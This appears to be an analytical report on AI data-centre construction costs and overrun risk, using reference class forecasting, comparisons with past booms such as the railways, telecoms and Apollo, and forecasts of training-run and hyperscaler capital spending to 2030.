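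The evidence for deception comes from interviews. Martin Wachs, who had supervised Flyvbjerg's doctorate, spoke to transport forecasters who admitted adjusting their numbers to please superiors, and Flyvbjerg's team later heard similar accounts. The interviews show that planners sometimes lie, but not how much of the average overrun lying explains. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method* (2025), review the wider debate and conclude that no single explanation dominates. One rival theory is the economist Albert Hirschman's "Hiding Hand", in which people underestimate difficulties, start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and then find creative solutions.

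AI companies have less reason than a city government to underestimate costs on purpose, since they usually pay for any overrun themselves. A developer who needs to win a tenant or a loan has more reason to do so, and private builders also underestimate costs out of optimism. The Channel Tunnel's private owner told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction costs ran 80% over budget and financing costs 140% over, while revenue was half the forecast, and the investors lost heavily.

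### How far to trust the database

Outsiders can't freely check Flyvbjerg's figures because many project owners share their data only on condition of confidentiality, so the best check is research with other data. A 2025 study from Boston University found that energy projects cost 40% more than expected on average and took almost two years longer than planned. Nuclear plants overran by 102.5%, not far from Flyvbjerg's 120%. Solar carried the lowest risk, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). The ranking of nuclear at the high end and solar at the low end therefore seems reliable.

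Transport figures are more disputed. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that only 34% of 542 projects overran, and that the average overrun across all 542 was 24%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that its researchers removed the 56 projects with the largest overruns and assumed no early overrun for many others whose data were missing. These are serious flaws. In a smaller set of 51 projects that the institute's researchers collected by hand, 65% overran and the average overrun was 52%. The frequency is lower than Flyvbjerg's 86% but the average is higher than his 28%, so the two sources disagree more about how common overruns are than about how large they are.

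The database also can't show whether a project was worth building. That depends on how valuable the result is, though Flyvbjerg has argued that overruns lead governments to waste money on the wrong projects. A site budgeted at $38 billion that cost $57 billion would have overrun by 50%, but it could still be a good investment if it earned close to the $40 billion a year that Nvidia's chief executive claims for a gigawatt. With half the expected customers, it might lose money even if it finished on budget.

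### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to correct a budget by looking at what happened to similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg's team later turned it into a practical tool for transport planners. The full method has five steps, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out:

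1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Collect their outcomes, such as cost overruns, and arrange them from best to worst.
3. Predict where the new project would fall in that range.
4. Judge how reliable such predictions are, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect).
5. Move the prediction towards the class average to allow for its unreliability.

The last step is a short calculation:

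corrected overrun = class average + reliability × (own prediction − class average)

If similar projects overran by 60% on average, a developer predicts a 10% overrun, and the reliability of such predictions is 0.4, the corrected forecast is 60 + 0.4 × (10 − 60) = 40%.

Infrastructure planners often replace steps 3 to 5 with a simpler rule. They choose a risk of overrun they can accept, such as 20%, find the percentage overrun that only 20% of past projects exceeded, and add that overrun to the budget. For a hydroelectric dam at that risk, they would add 104%.

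The choice of reference class matters a great deal. Suppose a hypothetical developer budgets $38 billion for an AI site with a gigawatt of IT power. One adviser thinks a data centre is ordinary construction and uses the reference class in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). Another thinks it is a complex plant with specialised equipment and uses the 216 nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019).

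| Acceptable risk of overrun | Roadworks: add | Budget | Nuclear: add | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | $43 billion | 67% | $63 billion |
| 20% | 44% | $55 billion | 202% | $115 billion |

The two advisers have the same estimate and accept the same 20% risk, yet their budgets differ by $60 billion. If the developer has already fixed the price of the servers and network, which account for $26 billion, only the other $12 billion needs an uplift. The budgets become $43 billion and $62 billion, and the gap falls to $19 billion. For a site like this, a firm price for the chips narrows the range more than a better forecasting method could.

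The figures for nuclear projects look too pessimistic. Limiting the risk of delay to 20% adds 104% to the schedule, so a two-year plan becomes just over four years. The slowest site in Epoch AI's records took 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Neither nuclear projects nor roadworks are a close match, but the roadworks figures are probably closer for the buildings.

Finished data centres would be a better reference class, but the class would quickly go out of date. According to Flyvbjerg, infrastructure projects have grown by only 1.5% to 2.5% a year in real terms over the past century, so a rail line from the 1990s is still a fair guide to a new one. The hardware cost of the leading AI cluster has nearly doubled each year, so every new record site is much larger than any finished one.

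Mariani and colleagues criticise the method more generally, citing studies in which experts' biases affected their choice of class, and one in which the method performed worst of those tested when the class was not specific enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite about a dozen evaluations in its favour, including a comparison on real construction projects in which it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. These results are compatible if the method works well only when the class closely matches the project.

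Planners also have to decide how much risk of overrun to accept. The Hong Kong report recommends 20% for a single project and 50% for a large portfolio, in which savings on some projects offset overruns on others. A company that builds many sites can budget too little if it follows the 50% rule. If nine sites finish on budget and the tenth costs three times its budget, the median overrun is zero, but the ten together cost 20% more than planned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore recommend using the mean overrun for portfolios.

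### Why solar panels became cheaper and reactors did not

Nuclear plants and solar farms are at opposite ends of the table partly because builders learn from repetition in one case and hardly at all in the other. Engineers describe the effect with a learning curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost of unit *n* = cost of the first unit × (1 − *L*)^(log₂ *n*)

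Here *L* is the learning rate. At a rate of 20%, if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11. Each doubling of output takes more units than the last, so a product with large sales keeps getting cheaper, while the cost of one built only a few dozen times soon stops falling.

Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20% for half a century. Their price fell from roughly $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to well under $1. Factories make the same panel millions of times, so a manufacturer can test a change within weeks and copy it everywhere. A solar farm can also start selling electricity before workers have installed all its panels.

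American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs, excluding interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the cost rose from about $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. Many reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost far more.

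Later American nuclear plants cost more to build than the first plants of the same design, and safety rules are only part of the reason, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). Indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. In recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

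Flyvbjerg and Gardner call this "negative learning". Engineers can't build a reactor quickly, run it for a while and fix the design, so they discover its problems during construction, when changes are most expensive. Most plants also differ from the one before, and each takes so long to build that few people work on several. Japan's Monju reactor, which the government launched in 1983, is an extreme case. After an accident, a cover-up and repeated failed restarts, Japan closed it in 2016. Including decommissioning, the project is likely to cost more than $15 billion.

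Reactor costs do not always rise as more are built. Lovering and colleagues found much milder increases outside the United States, and costs fell in South Korea, where companies built similar reactors one after another, often in pairs. France also standardised its reactors, but *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that their real cost still rose substantially. Repeating a design therefore seems to help, but it does not guarantee that costs fall.

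### Chips, data halls and power plants

Chips are the component most like solar panels. Factories make them by the million, and their computing speed per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year. Learning lowers production costs, but customers benefit only when there is enough capacity or competition. When buyers compete for a limited supply, prices can still rise. DRAM prices rose by 47% in a single quarter of 2026, though memory makers had not lost any manufacturing skill.

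Standard data halls are harder to classify, because companies build the same design repeatedly but its construction price keeps rising. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* forecast that cost pressure in newer markets would ease as local suppliers became established. The next year, American construction prices rose by 13%. Builders may still be learning. If a company cut its costs by 5% by doubling the number of halls it had built, but wages and equipment became 13% more expensive, each hall would still cost 7% more (1.13 × 0.95 ≈ 1.07). The price index combines the two effects, so it can't show how much builders have learned.

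New chip generations also interrupt learning. According to Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*, the industry began moving from air-cooled to liquid-cooled halls for AI in 2025. Crews who have learned to install one cooling system well then have to learn another. A company could avoid this by repeating an older design, but would have to give up the more efficient chips.

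Large power plants are the part of AI infrastructure most like reactors, though gas plants are much simpler. The cost of combined-cycle plants rose 66% over two years, mostly because turbines, equipment and labour were scarce, so the rise isn't evidence of negative learning. But each plant has to fit its own site, fuel supply and grid connection, which limits how much builders can learn from one project to the next. Small turbines, solar panels and batteries are standard products that a developer can add in stages, so they are less likely to have large overruns, even when their electricity costs more.

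Makers of small modular reactors hope to build them repeatedly in factories. Friedemann doubts that they will, because dozens of designs are competing and regulators have to study each one. A company that ordered a conventional reactor for its data centre would clearly belong in the nuclear reference class. If it budgeted $8 billion and seven years and accepted a 20% risk of overrun on each, it would have to plan for about $24 billion and 14 years. It would probably replace the site's chips at least twice in that time.

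## Comparison with the railway and telecoms booms and Apollo

A single AI site is comparable in size to a dam or a reactor, but the whole buildout is closer to a national effort such as laying the railways. Economists usually compare such efforts by dividing the spending by gross domestic product (GDP), because dollar totals are a poor measure across generations. The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, which is less than Amazon now spends on property and equipment every month. When Apollo's budget peaked, however, the American economy was only about a fortieth of its present size before adjusting for inflation.

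### What the AI figures count

Epoch AI puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier level. The estimate covers spending on computers, data-centre construction and network equipment in the United States, but not sites that American companies build abroad. Official statistics don't separate AI servers from office computers, so Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, assumed that ordinary spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend and attributed everything above it to AI, about 0.8% of GDP. That figure is too low if companies have cut back on office computers to pay for AI.

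Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives a larger total of about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, for data centres, computers and communications equipment. This figure is more recent and covers all communications equipment, including what telecoms companies and offices buy. The part above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

Van Nieuwerburgh starts from planned capacity instead of money already spent. He estimates that a 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion and that American capacity could grow by as much as 200 GW by 2032, which would cost $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, in an economy growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, that averages 2.8% of GDP. The result depends almost entirely on the 200 GW figure, and if companies built half as much, the share would be 1.4%.

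### Earlier efforts as a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh also gives averages for earlier American building booms, but these don't show the peaks. *Gallman's Annual Product Series, 1834–1909* (Gallman and Rhode, 2020) has yearly estimates of railway construction and national output. Dividing construction by output gives a peak of about 4.4% in 1871. Rhode asks anyone citing the figures to add that they "were not constructed for analysis as annual series", because Gallman meant them for averages over decades. They also leave out locomotives and wagons, though these made up only 9% of the railways' fixed capital in 1880 (Ulmer, 1954, *Long-Term Trends*).

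Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger still. Railway investment peaked at 7% of GDP, half of the country's total investment, according to *Railway Mania*. In the telecoms boom, capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP, in 2000. The peaks for Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

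| Effort | Years | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1840s, about five years | 7% at the peak | *Railway Mania* |
| American railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% on average, about 4.4% at the peak | Van Nieuwerburgh; Gallman and Rhode |
| American electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% on average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 0.4% at the peak | Congressional Research Service |
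| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% on average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | 0.4% at the peak | Congressional Research Service |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% on average, about 1.2% at the peak | Van Nieuwerburgh; company spending |
| Computing infrastructure | early 2026 | 1.4% | Epoch AI |
| Computing and all communications equipment | third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | Furman |
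| AI buildout, projected | 2025–2032 | 2.8% on average | Van Nieuwerburgh |

The projected 2.8% is larger than the railway boom's average but not its peak, although an article from Columbia Business School says it exceeds the peak. Some sources, including the investment newsletter article *Financed Like Utilities* (vedanjanam), give a figure of about 6% for the American railways in the 1880s. That looks too high, since Gallman and Rhode's revised figures for construction reach only about 4% in 1881. The 1.6% of GDP given for the interstates probably includes other roads, because over those 18 years it comes to more than $200 billion, while the government's final estimate for the whole system was about $129 billion.

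The fairest way to compare the AI and telecoms booms is by how much each added to normal spending. Telecoms companies were already spending about 0.6% of GDP in 1995, and their boom added roughly another 0.6 points at its height. AI has added about twice that. But telecoms was only part of the dot-com boom. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that AI investment, then around 1% of GDP, was half as large as the rise in all IT investment in the 1990s. Relative to their economies, Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large as AI's.

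AI spending passed that of Apollo and the Manhattan Project long ago as a share of GDP. Their 0.4% would be about $135 billion in today's economy, roughly what Meta alone plans to spend in 2026. The two programmes are also poor guides to how a boom ends. The government was their only customer, so neither had to make a profit, and funding fell quickly once they had met their goals. But AI companies need customers who will pay enough to cover the cost.

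### Why so little of the spending shows up in GDP

GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, American investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction come from abroad, which works out to 75% of the total. Companies are spending an extra 1.3% of GDP, so about 1% of GDP goes to foreign suppliers.

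Furman then ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the extra investment. In the model, the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend, doubled the effect to 0.6%. The buildout also displaced some other investment, because the economy was already close to full employment and the extra demand pushed up interest rates. Over the past year, non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs.

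Imports also explain why economists disagreed about how much AI investment contributed to American growth in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that it accounted for essentially all growth in the fourth quarter, while economists at Goldman Sachs said it made "basically zero" difference over the year, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The high figure counts the investment without subtracting imported equipment. The low figure measures how much more the United States produced because of AI investment, which is what people usually want to know. Neither figure measures what AI does for its users. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the effects on productivity were still small.

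Since most of the equipment is imported, a collapse in AI investment would also do less damage to American GDP than the size of that investment suggests. In Furman's simulation, losing both the buildout and the stock-market gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. However, Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended, and that the largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though it was small relative to GDP. They warn that a sharp fall in share prices could make an AI bust worse than earlier booms suggest.

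### How the earlier booms ended

The British railway boom ended badly for investors because companies built lines much faster than traffic grew. Between 1844 and 1850, the track in service grew from 2,240 to 6,621 miles. Yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,080, while a mile still cost about £35,000 to build, so revenue before running costs dropped from about 9% of the construction cost to 6%. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that investors had reliable figures showing that there would not be enough demand. Yet Britain kept a nationwide network that Odlyzko describes as "of great utility".

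American railways expanded in waves. Companies sold bonds to build lines into thinly settled country and counted on towns and farms to follow. In 1873 lenders stopped buying the bonds, and companies that needed new loans to finish their lines or pay interest on existing debt failed. By 1874 construction had fallen 70% from its 1871 level, to about 1% of national output. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, compares the AI buildout with this boom and calls the railway boom the last time private capital flooded into a new infrastructure technology on such a scale. Construction recovered to about 4% of output by 1881, but another panic followed in 1893. According to vedanjanam, the two panics bankrupted hundreds of companies.

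Rail traffic eventually caught up with the track. Ulmer calculated that in 1882 the railways had $15 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, at constant prices. The ratio fell to 6.5 by 1900 and 2.5 by 1948. A line must be complete before it can carry a train, so early traffic uses only a fraction of its capacity, and later traffic needs little more than extra wagons and passing track. One study, summarised by ITIF (2020), estimated that American GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways. Much of this gain went to farmers and manufacturers, and it came too late to help the investors who had lost their money in 1873.

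The telecoms boom followed the same pattern over a shorter period. Many companies laid parallel fibre-optic networks, often with borrowed money, to compete for the same expected growth in internet traffic. Meanwhile, better equipment at the ends of each cable let a single fibre carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the length of cable. By 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. Prices collapsed and companies including Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, although WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud. New owners bought the networks cheaply and used them for years.

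*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that a technology can transform the economy without earning investors enough to justify the price they paid.

### What would be left of an AI site

Owners of railways and fibre could wait for customers, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. If customers for a new gigawatt of IT power arrived five years late and chips lost 28% of their value a year, the $26 billion of servers and network equipment would by then be worth about $5 billion. The $12 billion of buildings, land and utility works, written off evenly over the 14 years that Epoch AI's factor implies, would still be worth $7.7 billion. Together, these assets would be worth a third of their original price. A railway with the 50-year life that Gallman assumed for structures would have kept 90% of its value over the same five years. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure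 Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s.

The surviving third probably understates what the public would inherit. The fourteen-year lifespan is a financial assumption, and substations, power lines and building shells can last for decades. A grid connection may even gain value, since new ones take years to get. But a data hall may need refitting for newer racks, and a power line to a remote campus is useful only if somebody else wants electricity there.

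Unused fibre kept its capacity for decades and held prices down long after the telecoms crash, whereas surplus chips would be out of date in a few years. Investors in an AI bust could therefore lose a larger share of their money than railway or telecoms investors did, though chip makers' orders might recover sooner. Many chip loans fall due within five years, so lenders would have little time to wait for a recovery.

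### Shortages then and now

The best argument against the telecoms comparison is that AI capacity is in full use. Almost all the fibre was idle in 2002, while in 2026 customers are paying more to renew rentals of old chips. Memory is scarce as well, and Carollo and colleagues think prices for some data-centre inputs may rise further for a time. Scarce electricity also makes overbuilding harder. Telecoms companies could lay cable beside a rival's whenever they could raise the money, but data-centre developers also need enough power from the grid.

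Shortages show only that there is enough demand for the capacity already running. Revenue per mile on Britain's railways rose to £3,470 in 1845, which encouraged people to invest in new lines, and it fell only after those lines opened. The data centers now under construction will open into 2028 and beyond, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects the addition of up to 200 GW to an American total of about 50 GW. Whether customers will fill them depends on how fast businesses take up AI, and Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. That leaves a great deal of room for growth, but railway promoters could have said the same in the 1840s, when many towns had no station.

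## How far the cost can keep rising

Several forecasts of AI's cost are now old enough to check. The highest forecast for a single training run was much too high, while forecasts for the largest clusters and for total spending have so far been too low.

### Three forecasts and what happened

*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that in August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". No known final training run has come close to $10 billion. The most expensive 2025 run that Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, at about $500 million.

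Amodei may have meant more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. If a model's cost includes a year of experiments, it did pass $1 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure of $10 billion is not far above the purchase price of Colossus, about $7 billion.

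Cottier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023, and at 2.4-fold growth a year, that cost would reach $1.3 billion by March 2027.

The best recent test is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the run cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, assuming it took 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Estimates based on rental prices like these are usually about twice the amortised cost. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs with their servers and network cost nearly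 $5 billion, and a run of that length would use up $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion of their value.

Astra therefore probably cost about as much as Grok 4 did a year earlier. From GPT-4 to Astra, the amortised cost grew about twofold a year, well below Epoch AI's current trend of 3.5-fold. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* follows Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and also shows the record cost at roughly ten times GPT-4's. The data may be incomplete, because Epoch AI has no estimates for 2026's frontier models and another company may have trained a larger model.

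Another possibility is that developers found cheaper ways to improve their models for a while. OpenAI has published figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training. The score has been improving again since GPT-5.3, which may mean that larger pretraining runs are back.

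Jensen Huang wrote that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", according to The Next Web (2026). A training run that used all of them for as long as Astra's run lasted would have an amortised cost of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. If OpenAI starts such a run in 2027, the timing of Cottier and colleagues' forecast will have been almost exactly right.

In the third forecast, Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus in March 2025 and projected that the leading AI cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. They also published intermediate projections.

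| June of | Projected power | Projected hardware cost | Projected H100-equivalents | Largest known or planned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 600 MW | $14 billion | 500,000 | New Carlisle, March 2026: 1.1 GW, about $24 billion, 700,000 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | $25 billion | 1 million | Colossus 2, November 2026: 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 2 GW | $50 billion | 3 million | Hyperion, due January 2028: 3.7 million |
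| 2029 | 5 GW | $100 billion | 8 million | none |
| 2030 | 9 GW | $200 billion | 20 million | none |

The largest sites are about a year ahead of the projection. If Meta's Hyperion opens when Epoch AI expects, the lead will shrink to seven or eight months.

Reaching 9 GW at one site by 2030 looks much harder. A gigawatt of capacity takes about two years to build, so a site of that size would probably have to break ground by the middle of 2028. The largest Stargate sites with published schedules are about 2 GW. SB Energy's planned gas plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, would supply enough power, but large turbines are scarce.

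A site is more likely to reach the projected cost of $200 billion than the projected 9 GW of power. Pilz and colleagues projected about $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt, but Bernstein expects Vera Rubin racks to cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $200 billion would buy only about 6 GW, a third less than projected.

### Four more years at different rates

Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in cost after a few years. The table starts with a run that cost $0.5 billion in late 2026 and applies three of the growth rates from earlier sections through late 2030. A 105-day run uses up about 9% of its hardware's value, so the hardware costs about 11 times as much as the run.

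| Growth per year | Multiple after four years | Cost of the run | Purchase price of its hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 13 | $6.5 billion | $70 billion |
| 2.4× | 33 | $17 billion | $180 billion |
| 3.5× | 150 | $75 billion | $800 billion |

Published projections also vary widely. In 2024 Epoch AI's median projection put the hardware cost of the most expensive model at $140 billion in 2030, based on costs roughly tripling each year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Meyer that this was "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, warned in 2023 that training one model could in theory cost more than American GDP by the mid-2030s. He thought a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1% of GDP. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from Astra's, they would pass 1% of today's GDP, about $340 billion, in early 2032. At 2.4-fold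 a year, they would pass it in 2034.

### The argument from shares

Training runs, chip sales and capital spending cannot all keep growing at their present rates, because the runs use the chips and the spending pays for them. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing as the year before. Together, these rates imply that the computing they buy grows about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the largest run's share of the world's computing doubles each year.

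The starting share of the world's AI compute is small. A Blackwell GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Astra's run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, when the total was tripling each year. At that rate, there would be about 28 million by the middle of 2026, and Astra would have used about 0.9% of them.

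If the world's total of AI chips now grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, one training run of the same length would need 14% of them by mid-2030 and over half by mid-2032. Five companies training on that scale at once would need more than 70% in 2030, leaving little for customers. The supply of chips would start to limit training runs around 2030, or earlier if developers keep most of their chips for experiments and paying users, as they do now.

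Longer runs would postpone this, since a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips for the same amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but its researchers think runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if runs kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the longest in 2030 would last 16 months, which is more than they consider worthwhile.

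Companies face the same limit sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and says its share estimates are tentative. But even if the two companies started at 10%, they would reach 80% only about two and a half years later.

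Taking chips from other users also raises the price of chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, and by May a GPU-hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. AI companies' bills are therefore growing partly because the same computing costs more.

Once the two companies could no longer increase their share of the world's computing, they could quadruple their own each year only if the world's total also quadrupled. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

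### Forecasts of spending to 2030

Most professional forecasters expect spending to grow quickly in 2027 and much more slowly afterwards. JPMorgan's strategists expect AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off (Bloomberg, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, 2026). UBS also expects $1.4 trillion in 2027, but starts from $1 trillion in 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, 2026). The banks' figures for 2026 differ probably because they count different things as AI spending.

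The investment company Vanguard has charted the consensus of analysts who follow the hyperscalers. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) gives Moody's forecast for the same companies plus CoreWeave. The research firm TrendForce also includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026).

| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 and later |
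|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI industry | over $0.7 trillion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | roughly flat, $7 trillion in all for 2027–2031 |
| UBS | AI industry | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion in 2028 |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | $0.78 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $0.8 trillion | over $1 trillion | none |
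| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies | $0.96 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | none |

JPMorgan's strategists assume that the industry will settle into a steady rate of building, adding 151 GW of capacity between 2027 and 2031, or about 30 GW a year. The cost works out to about $46 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's price for Vera Rubin. UBS assumes that some projects will slip and some neoclouds will merge, but that total spending won't collapse, since neoclouds account for only 8% of it. The consensus is probably flat after 2028 partly because companies rarely publish spending plans that far ahead.

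In June 2026, Goldman Sachs strategist Ryan Hammond estimated that hyperscaler capex would reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 if the additional investment in AI came to 2–3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms. His upper limit was $1.4 trillion, the most that the companies' cash flow and the market for highly rated bonds could support, according to Long Yue (2026), in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. The $1.1 trillion estimate depends on which past boom is used for comparison, since railway investment peaked well above 3% of output in both the United States and Britain.

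Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. The analysts' consensus for 2027 was about $920 billion in June 2026 and has since risen to $1.1 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026 the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion, 2.18 times as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That is well above the 1.7-fold trend, although some of the increase came from higher memory prices.

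The companies' contracts and plans suggest slower growth than in recent years. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of more than $895 billion, of which about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (Digitec, 2026) reports that about $70 billion is due within twelve months, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from then through 2030. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on computing, and if that kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $116 billion by the middle of 2027. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so its commitments are closer to a minimum than a forecast. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity growth will slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

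If the five hyperscalers' capital spending levels off at $1.2 trillion a year, training costs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year until 2030, because the hardware for one run would then cost two thirds of what all five companies spend. At 2.4-fold growth, the hardware would cost 15% of their spending. That is less than Amazon expects to spend in 2026, so one very large company could still afford it.

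### What could slow the growth

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main limit. If gas plants supplied all of the 30 GW a year that JPMorgan forecasts, data centres would need about half the turbines that the world's manufacturers can now make. Moody's expects American data centres to take longer and cost more to build than planned.

Memory supply may limit the growth of AI computing more than power does in 2027 and 2028. Buyers have already booked almost all of the AI memory that manufacturers will produce in those years, according to Moody's. Until new factories open, a company that spends more on chips will mostly push up the price or take memory from other buyers. Capital spending could then keep rising while computing capacity grows more slowly.

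Lenders' willingness to fund AI infrastructure matters most after 2027, because developers usually raise money well before a site opens and much of the funding for 2027 is already in place. If lenders pull back in 2027, most of the effect will appear in 2028, when JPMorgan already expects spending to stop growing. The bank expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and thinks debt markets are approaching their capacity. It also expects $2.9 trillion of equity funding over five years, mostly from the hyperscalers' own cash flow.

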